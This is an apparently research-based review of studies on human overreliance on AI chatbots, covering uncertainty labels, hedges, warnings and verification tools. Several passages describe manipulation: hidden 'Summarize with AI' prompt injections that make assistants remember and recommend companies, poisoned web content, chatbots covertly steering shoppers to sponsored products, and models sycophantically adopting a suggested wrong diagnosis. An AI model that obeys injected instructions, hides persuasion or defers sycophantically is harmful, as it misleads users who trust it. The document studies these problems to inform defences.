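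This last result matters most for factual questions that a reader can't check. Two obstacles limited the covert political campaign. It had to wait for the subject to come up, and then it had to argue against an opinion the user already held. Both obstacles are mostly absent when someone asks which medicine is safe with alcohol, because she has raised the subject herself, wants an answer and may have no opinion to defend. Velez and colleagues did not test false answers to questions like this, so their 1-point result gives little reassurance about such answers.

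### Manipulated recommendations

Companies are already trying to manipulate how assistants answer shopping questions. Microsoft (2026) describes websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons carry hidden instructions. When a user clicks the button, the instructions tell her assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. This is a form of prompt injection whose effect can appear much later, when she asks an unrelated question and has forgotten the button. Microsoft found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries, but these counts don't show how often assistants obeyed or users bought anything.

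Other manipulators publish false material and let the chatbot find it. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot dog eating champion, a claim he had made up.

The same article reports that the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. Some of these sites may have been built to deceive shoppers directly rather than through chatbots.

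In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether shoppers notice when a chatbot steers them. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

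| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, listed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. Only 22.3% of participants with the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did named the promoted books correctly 80.1% of the time. Tang and Shin (2026) also tested undisclosed advertising in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, and many of their participants said the AI had influenced their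 decisions.

Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, as the covert political campaign would suggest, but the hidden version's rate was still nearly twice the search page's. Labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. Wording may partly explain the low detection score with labels, since a person can see that a book is sponsored without thinking the chatbot was biased.

Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. Such a small drop may be sensible, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random and those books were no worse than the others on average. A seller who pays for promotion, or sets up a fake shop, may offer something much worse.

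## Showing users how uncertain the model is

Labels that show how uncertain a model is have had larger effects than labels marking books as sponsored, which barely changed what shoppers chose. However, some uncertainty labels made people agree with the model more or check its answers less. Designers can express the uncertainty in the wording of an answer, show it as a score or a colour, or use it to list passages to check.

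### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedging on 404 American crowdworkers, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an invented AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and half were wrong.

In two groups, a hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in a random half of the answers. One group read first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other read impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

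| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

(The group without AI never saw its answers, so its 58.4% is coincidental agreement.)

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6.1 percentage points and raised accuracy by 8.9. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but neither effect was statistically significant.

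Because answers got hedges at random, the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Searching worked well on these questions. People without AI, who nearly always searched, were the most accurate group and took less time per question than people who saw unhedged AI answers.

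The two phrasings also seem to have worked differently. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, so they mostly doubted the hedged answers. In the first-person group, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. "I'm not sure" may have made people doubt the whole system. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, and people in the first-person group were less inclined to use the system again.

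Doubting the AI in general helped here because it was wrong half the time. If the model were more accurate and hedged mainly when it was wrong, people would do better to doubt only the hedged answers. The impersonal phrasing may therefore be more useful than the overall results suggest.

Hedging also has a cost. On wrong answers, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, but on right answers it lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, adding the hedge changes a reader's expected accuracy, in percentage points, by

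$$8.4(1-p) - 3.0p$$

which is positive only when $p$ is below about 0.74. The same calculation for impersonal hedges gives about 0.57. The differences behind these thresholds are uncertain, but they suggest that hedging every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time would make its readers slightly less accurate.

### Scores for an answer, a step or a word

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared scores at three levels of detail. Their 192 American participants, nearly all with a degree, answered eight similar medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw no scores. The others saw the same answers with one of these displays:

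- Whole answer: a bar showing a single percentage that the model had stated.
- Reasoning steps: a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each.
- Words: red shading, darker where the model had given a word a lower probability.

The shading came from token probabilities. If a word consists of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, its uncertainty is

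$$1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would get a score of 0.29.

| Display | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No score | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Word-level shading raised users' overall agreement with the model's answers from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was almost the same for right and wrong answers, so the shading made people more likely to agree without helping them tell the two apart. One possible reason is that most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so most of the text looks reliable. A word's probability also depends on phrasing, so a model can split probability between "big" and "large" while giving a false claim a high probability.

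The whole-answer score had the smallest gap, but the differences in gap between displays were not statistically significant.

Participants who saw the step-level diagram opened links for 31.8% of questions and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for participants without scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking outside sources, which they consider a risk. However, people with the diagram searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%), while people without scores showed no significant difference. The diagram may therefore have reduced searches mainly when the answer was right. The paper's figures for links are inconsistent, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for opening links.

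None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without scores and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them. Participants' own checks often failed too. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got half of the questions wrong. The researchers deliberately left the scores uncalibrated, as they would be in many current systems, so calibrated scores might have helped more. The displays also used different measures of uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail.

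### Colouring the numbers that matter

Colour worked better in a shopping task by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. Participants chose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment, 90 people used either ordinary web search or GPT-3.5. Those using GPT-3.5 took about half as long and did just as well on four easy comparisons. On a fifth, the model tended to report cargo space with the seats up instead of down, and only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

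The second experiment gave 120 people an older model, GPT-3, because its token probabilities were available. Some participants saw measurements coloured red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and green otherwise. On the comparison where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people without colours chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green and 53% of those who saw only red.

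The colours helped by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who saw the colours and began by asking for a full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question when the first answer was reliable, and 15 of 31 did when it was likely to be wrong.

However, the researchers had made the red markings unusually dependable. They gave GPT-3 the correct measurements in advance for every query except the first in the last task, so red usually marked a real error and asking again produced the right figure. A user of an ordinary chatbot might ask again and get the same wrong number. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of participants who saw the colours chose the wrong car.

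This design also marked only the few numbers the decision depended on, which may be why it helped more than shading every word in a medical answer.

### Finding the doubtful passages in a long answer

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a reader with a score for each one still has to decide which to check first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the doubtful passages. It uses signals from the model's text generation, such as token probabilities, to estimate the chance $P$ that evidence supports a passage, and gives the passage a priority of $1-P$. It also looks for statements that seem to conflict with each other. It shows the reader what might be wrong with each passage and how to check it.

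In July 2026, the researchers reported a test with 18 people aged 18 to 26. Each prepared two AI-written articles for a teammate and could check only five statements in each. They used U-Lens for one article, and for the other they saw a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence, based on the same statistical model.

U-Lens's ranking helped people choose what to check. They spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels, and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their verdicts on the statements they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

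It also drew attention away from the unmarked text. One participant said there was "no way" they would verify an unmarked sentence, and six worried about fragmented reading or a weaker grasp of the whole text. Mei and colleagues measured how well people used their checks, not how many errors remained in the finished articles. Suppose an article contains ten errors and the display marks eight. A reader who corrects those eight and skims the rest will miss the other two, and may be more confident in the article than someone who had no display.

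The articles came from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the researchers avoided articles with almost no errors. In such an article, most of the passages at the top of the list would be false alarms.

### What misleading confidence labels do

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) controlled how well a simulated AI's stated confidence matched the accuracy of its advice. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, each with five options. After each answer, they saw the AI's advice, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half the puzzles.

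On eight puzzles, the confidence label was high for right advice and low for wrong advice. On seven, the labels were reversed, and the other five had the middle label. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) when the label matched the advice, but by only 2 points (0 to 4) when it was reversed.

Fregosi and colleagues call these conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but they differ mainly in discrimination, which is how well the confidence labels separate right advice from wrong. In the calibrated condition, right advice was always labeled high and wrong advice low, and the miscalibrated condition reversed this. A real model's confidence falls somewhere in between. Because participants saw both kinds mixed together, high and low labels were a good guide on only 8 of 15 puzzles, yet the labels still strongly influenced participants.

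Overconfident labels made people more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. The study measures this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if people who started out right gave in to wrong advice more often than they resisted it. The ratio was 0.46 when the wrong advice was labeled high-confidence and 0.14 when it was labeled low-confidence. Both are below 1, so most people who started with the right answer kept it, even when the wrong advice was labeled high-confidence.

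Underconfident labels had a larger effect. Among people who started out wrong, the corresponding ratio, which is above 1 if they rejected right advice more often than they accepted it, was 0.53 for high-confidence advice and 5.96 for low-confidence advice. This matters a lot on hard questions, where most people start out wrong. In a pilot study, people working alone solved about 26% of such puzzles.

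This may explain a 2022 finding by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, cited by Fregosi and colleagues, that exaggerating an AI's confidence can sometimes improve people's decisions. If people reject too much good advice, higher stated confidence leads them to accept more of it. But they also accept more bad advice, so the benefit depends on how often the AI is right.

Users' ratings are a poor basis for choosing how to display uncertainty. Participants rated the usefulness of high-confidence advice at 2.48 out of 4 and low-confidence advice at 1.87, but they rated accurate confidence labels only slightly higher than reversed ones (2.21 and 2.09). A developer who followed these ratings would have more reason to make a model sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

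The study had no group that saw advice without labels, so it can't show how much good labels add. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, and differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

### A traffic light based on three models

When a model's confidence in its own answer is unreliable, a developer can ask other models to judge the answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this on 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light signal.

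The trial's registration describes how the light works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, so the adviser's own model is one of the three judges. If $\bar{c}$ is the average of their ratings and $b$ is ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, the colour is

$$
\text{light} = \begin{cases} \text{red} & \text{if } \bar{c} < b \\ \text{orange} & \text{if } b \leq \bar{c} < 100\% \\ \text{green} & \text{if } \bar{c} = 100\% \end{cases}
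$$

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 40% average 80%, so the light is red even though two of the ratings are the maximum. If the third rating were 60%, the average would be about 87% and the light would be orange. The light is green only if all three ratings are 100%.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

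Because the treatment group saw both cues, the trial can't separate their effects. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it couldn't show which recommendations were wrong. It probably also overstated the reliability of advice that was wrong half the time by design. The light seems more likely to have caused the gain, although a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes may have made physicians more careful in general.

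Agreement between models is most informative when they make different mistakes. Suppose three models act as judges, and each misses 20% of wrong recommendations. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of the errors. If they always fail on the same cases, all three will miss 20%, and the second and third judges will catch no errors that the first missed.

The trial was a favourable test because people, rather than GPT-5.1 itself, had made the errors, so the model had a good chance of recognising them. It would probably be more likely to approve its own mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that models from different companies can also share errors.

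Misleading information in a case can also affect several models at once. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, suggesting an incorrect diagnosis lowered the accuracy of all five models tested. When the models were told that a specialist had endorsed the diagnosis, their average accuracy fell to 35.5%. Their stated confidence was 41 points higher than their accuracy, and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Averaging confidence ratings like these would give a doctor little warning about which diagnoses to doubt.

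### When a display can help

An uncertainty display can help users only if it separates right answers from wrong ones, and even a good display produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. For example, a display that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones will flag more right answers than wrong ones if fewer than one in nine answers is wrong.

| Model's accuracy | Flagged wrong answers per 1,000 | Flagged right answers per 1,000 | False alarms as a share of flags |
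| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| 95% | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 99% | 8 | 99 | 93% |

Participants in the medical experiments on hedges and scores, the puzzle study, and the physician trial had good reason to take warnings seriously, because the advice they saw was wrong half the time. Someone using a model that is right 99% of the time could check a dozen flagged answers, find nothing wrong and start ignoring the flags, even though the flags catch four out of five errors.

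People also have to understand the signal as the designer meant it. One participant in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". In the hedging experiment, some people saw the hedges as encouragement to check, and others as a way to avoid liability. A green light in the physician trial meant three models were certain, but a doctor might think it meant someone had confirmed the diagnosis. Developers can test for this by asking users how likely an answer with each label is to be right, then comparing their estimates with the actual accuracy.

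Finally, a display does little against an attacker who can easily change what it shows. Obadinma and Zhu found that altered prompts can change a model's stated confidence. Adding more models is a weak defence if they all read the same planted web page, because they may all accept its false claim. An attacker can also test versions of the page on the same public models until the light turns green. A false green light could leave users worse off than no light, because people who have learned to check only red answers won't check this one. A signal is harder to manipulate if it draws on evidence the attacker can't edit, such as a separately maintained database of drug interactions, but many questions have no such source.

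## Warnings, required effort and checking tools

A developer can also try to correct misplaced trust without estimating how uncertain the model is. A chatbot can remind people to check its answers, make them do part of the work, or offer a button that searches for evidence. These measures often reduce how many wrong answers people follow, but several also reduce how many right answers they follow.

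### A disclaimer, highlighting and a missing answer

Bo and colleagues compared three interventions in their experiment with law school logic questions and jars of chickpeas or jellybeans. Each of the 400 participants answered two questions of each kind alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice, and the others saw one of these versions:

- Disclaimer: ordinary advice followed by a reminder to verify it.
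- Highlighting: ordinary advice with words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if it was below about 61%.
- Implicit answer: an argument that supported an answer without stating it. For the jars, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation.

Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance with the ratio described earlier. The ratio is above 1 when people follow helpful advice (advice that would improve their answer) more often than unhelpful advice. The table gives the results for the logic questions.

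| Version of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer improved the score significantly (p = 0.04). Highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. People also followed right advice less often with either one, though chance could explain those drops.

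None of the interventions significantly changed how many logic questions people got right. One reason is that the score counts rejecting wrong advice as a success even when the person's own answer is wrong. That must have happened often, because participants working alone got only 36% of these five-option questions right.

The evidence that the disclaimer worked is also weak, because it is a single p-value of 0.04. The researchers tested this score 12 times across the two tasks, including separate tests for three definitions of reliance in the jar task, and did not correct for multiple tests. If the tests were independent and no intervention worked, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The real chance is lower because the jar tests overlap.

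### Why people also rejected good advice

No intervention improved the score on the jar questions. With the implicit answer, participants had to finish a calculation to learn what number the model recommended. The share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Bo and colleagues suggest that many participants didn't think the calculation was worth the effort. It took the same effort whether the advice was good or bad, so it discouraged people from using either.

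Highlighting had a milder effect. People still moved part of the way towards helpful advice, but only 30% adopted it almost completely, down from 47%. Red words can appear in both right and wrong answers, and they seem to have made people hesitate in general.

The disclaimer may have worked better on logic questions because they contain everything needed to check the answer. With the jars, many of the beans were out of sight, so nobody could count them and a reminder to verify the answer couldn't help much.

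Participants also misjudged their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence in their answers rose more after they followed wrong advice or rejected right advice than after they made the right choice (p = 0.02). When each group was analyzed separately, this difference was significant only for highlighting. Among people who followed the advice, those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was wrong, as they should.

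All three interventions made participants rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also lowered their ratings of its accuracy. The implicit answer took the most time. On the jar questions, the time people spent on the advice, relative to their first attempt, was nearly twice as long with the implicit answer as with ordinary advice. The disclaimer added little time.

### General warnings and specific ones

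Participants in this experiment saw the disclaimer at most four times, but a daily user might see such a disclaimer thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people doubt an answer, check it and rely on it, treating these separately. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the falsehoods they read.

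More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people learned where an AI system tended to fail and became better at spotting its errors on three kinds of task. This makes sense because a general warning applies equally to every answer, whereas a specific one helps people decide which answers to check. But the developer has to know where the model fails and update the warning when a new model fails somewhere else. A course in AI literacy could teach people about these failures at greater length.

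### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and scheduled pauses interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with a simulated AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before chatbots were in general use. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

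In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some also saw the AI's confidence. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
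| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people followed it 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% without them. Even with the forcing designs, people did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI.

Forced thinking didn't significantly change overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. On the rest, the averages imply that people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately, and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. This rough estimate suggests that forced thinking made people follow good advice less often, which cancelled most of the gain from rejecting bad advice.

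Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses designs based on customer satisfaction might pick one that leaves more errors uncaught.

Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forced thinking may mostly help people who enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, only those people improved significantly on the whole task, which meant picking an ingredient and choosing a substitute. But the benefits look fairly even on the easier half, picking the ingredient, where those people improved from 8% to 29% and the others from 9% to 26%.

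### Forced thinking with language models

Bo and colleagues point out that having people answer alone before seeing advice is itself a form of forced thinking. Everyone in their experiment did this, including the group given ordinary advice, which still followed 56% of the wrong advice on logic. The results therefore show what a developer might gain by adding each of their three interventions to forced thinking.

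Asking users to answer first is impractical when they want a chatbot to write a report. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most remedies for overreliance were designed for choices between right and wrong answers, while people who write with AI want to work without interruption. An alternative is to ask users questions about the model's work before they accept it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people were better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an answer.

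In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks, three of them with planted errors. Before deciding whether the work was ready to use, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

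Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. However, the only significant difference was between the assumptions group and the what-if group, and neither differed significantly from the group without questions. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who answered questions about assumptions were less accurate than people who answered none. This analysis exactly reversed the raw ranking of the four groups and also reversed which tasks were harder, so a coding mistake seems possible. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is poor evidence that either kind of question works.

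Participants in all four groups reported similar mental effort, so the questions did not make the tasks more tiring. Participants again preferred the less effective design. They found the what-if questions more helpful, although people who answered them missed the most errors.

### Buttons for checking an answer

Chatbots could also do some of the checking when a user asks for it. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested this on 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, in a style that was either more or less conversational. Participants had one of four checking options:

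- no way to check the answer,
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect,
- a button they had to click before continuing,
- a button they could click if they wanted to.

People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people having a weaker sense that they were dealing with a machine that lacks human judgement. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that some of the false claims were absurd, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

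The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did. People who choose to check may already be more doubtful, so we can't tell from the optional button alone whether checking caused the drop. The required button is a fairer test because participants had to click it.

The experiment is good evidence that a warning matters only if people act on it. Because every answer was wrong, it doesn't show whether checking helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, or whether it also makes them doubt accurate health advice. Liao and Sundar also measured an attitude, how credible people found the information, and people may act differently when they have a real illness to treat.

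### When the source is wrong too

Checking an answer against a second source is only useful if that source is more likely to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the second source agrees with 90% of its right answers. If the source also agrees with 20% of the wrong answers, its agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 90% to 98%. If it agrees with 80% of the wrong answers, perhaps because it and the model drew on the same web pages, its agreement raises the chance only to 91%, though the user sees the same reassuring result.

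Searching the web for information about false or misleading news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true in five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues cite. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to find unreliable results.

Good sources don't always stop users from believing false answers. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, participants had external sources to judge ChatGPT's medical statements with, but many still believed two deliberately false ones, about recovery and tremor symptoms. Participants benefited from authoritative links but struggled with vague wording.

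Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI tools during their quiz were more accurate, while people who used ordinary web search were not. People chose their own sources, so those who opened a second chatbot may have differed in other ways. The test also favoured using a second chatbot, because the researchers had assigned the wrong answers and another model was not especially likely to repeat them.

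Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer and turns to a search engine may therefore first read a less reliable AI answer.

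The wording of a question also affects how well it checks a claim. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tests assistants with questions from two imaginary users, one who is checking a claim and one who already believes it. The paper cites evidence that AI systems are more likely to accept misinformation when the question assumes it is true. Asking "Does ginger treat cancer?" is therefore probably a better check than asking "Why does ginger treat cancer?"

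### A doctor and a model compare their diagnoses

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a system that compares a doctor's diagnosis with GPT-4's. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticise each diagnosis. Doctors could then discuss the case with it. This gives doctors competing views to weigh, as arguments for and against an answer do, except that one of the views is the doctor's own.

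The 70 American doctors worked on up to six written cases in an hour. The second-opinion group diagnosed each case with ordinary resources such as Google, gave their answers to the model, and could then revise them. The first-opinion group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. Two other doctors scored the answers on a 19-point scale that covered the reasoning, next steps and final diagnosis.

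| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors, ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors, model as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors, model as first opinion | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's answers before they saw the model's analysis. With the model's help, both groups scored significantly higher than this, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the second-opinion group.

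These scores are weak evidence about overreliance, because a high score could come from careful comparison or from copying the model. The model alone scored at least as well as either group, so a doctor who copied it without thinking would have scored about 87%. The researchers planted no errors, and they did not report how often doctors followed the model's wrong suggestions.

The second-opinion design makes it possible to study overreliance because it records each doctor's judgment before they see the model's answer. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the model and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. Those 12 cases are the trial's closest approximation to a count of harmful reliance. To measure overreliance properly, researchers would need to identify the model's errors and count how often doctors gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

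The trial also can't show that the comparison caused the improvement, because no group received the model's advice without the special instructions. Everett and colleagues point to the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors gained almost nothing from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. But 32% of the doctors in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

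The model's opinion was also not independent of the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases and in only 3% of first-opinion cases. This happened even though the model was instructed to disregard the doctor's answer. A doctor who starts with a wrong diagnosis may therefore see the model repeat it and take this as confirmation. A developer could prevent this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

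### How the interventions compare

Deliberate deception in this table means that someone was trying to get past the intervention. Planting errors in the advice is a weaker test.

| Intervention | What the user must do | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Tested against deliberate deception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclaimer (logic) | Read a reminder | Followed 12 points less | Followed 5 points more, possibly chance | No, planted errors |
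| Highlighting (logic) | Notice and check marked words | Followed 18 points less | Followed 14 points less, possibly chance | No, planted errors |
| Implicit answer (logic) | Work out the recommendation | Followed 19 points less | Followed 8 points less, possibly chance | No, planted errors |
| Forced thinking (meals) | Click, wait or answer first | Followed 16 points less | About 5 points less accurate, rough estimate | No, planted errors |
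| Questions about a plan | Examine its assumptions | No significant change | No significant change | No, planted errors |
| Checking button | Click to look for evidence | Less credible to people who clicked | Not tested | Partly, false health claims |
| Second opinion | Answer first, then compare | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | No, the model's own answers |

An attacker might get past some of these interventions more easily than others. A checking button offers little protection if it searches the web and finds the attacker's page. Having users answer the question themselves first seems harder to defeat, because they form a view before reading anything the attacker has written. But they need to know enough to form a view, and in the experiments with planted errors, many people abandoned their first answer.

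### Measuring overreliance before release

Before releasing a model, developers usually test how often it is correct, and often how well it resists attacks. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring and reducing overreliance should also become central to how developers study and deploy language models. Their suggestions include recording how much of an answer people use, whether they open sources or ask follow-up questions, and how confident they are at the end, but they don't lay out a particular test.

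Before release, a developer could give the new model to one group of people, withhold it from another, and compare their results. Bo and colleagues give a practical reason to involve real users. Highlighting uncertain words is reasonable on technical grounds, but it made people hesitate over good advice, which only an experiment with people could reveal.

Ibrahim and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that overreliance is uncommon or harmless, since the known cases of harm are isolated. They reply that researchers lack good ways of measuring overreliance in ordinary use, so a shortage of evidence proves little. This is fair, but it is a better reason to find out how common the problem is than to assume that it is common.

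Another objection is that the problem will shrink as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that the remaining errors will be more convincing and harder to detect. Both could be true, since models could make fewer errors while people follow a larger share of them. The test also requires more answers as models improve. It takes roughly 270 wrong answers to estimate, to within about 6 percentage points, how often people follow them. Participants would have to see 2,700 answers to encounter that many errors if the model is wrong 10% of the time, and 27,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Developers could select questions that the model gets wrong, but people might then notice the errors and become more careful than in ordinary use.

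Ibrahim and colleagues accept that schools, employers and regulators matter in dealing with overreliance, but argue that regulators need measurements before they can set rules. This is their reply to another possible objection, that these institutions should deal with overreliance because better design can't fix a social problem. Organisations that deploy chatbots may also want the measurements to protect themselves. Blanchard and colleagues cite a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

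A required score could also encourage bad design if it counted only overreliance. Suppose a model is right in 90 of every 100 cases where it disagrees with a user, and highlighting has the same effect as it did on the logic questions. Highlighting would stop people from following about 2 wrong answers but make them reject about 13 more right ones. A developer judged only on overreliance would score better for making the product less useful, so any such test should report both numbers.

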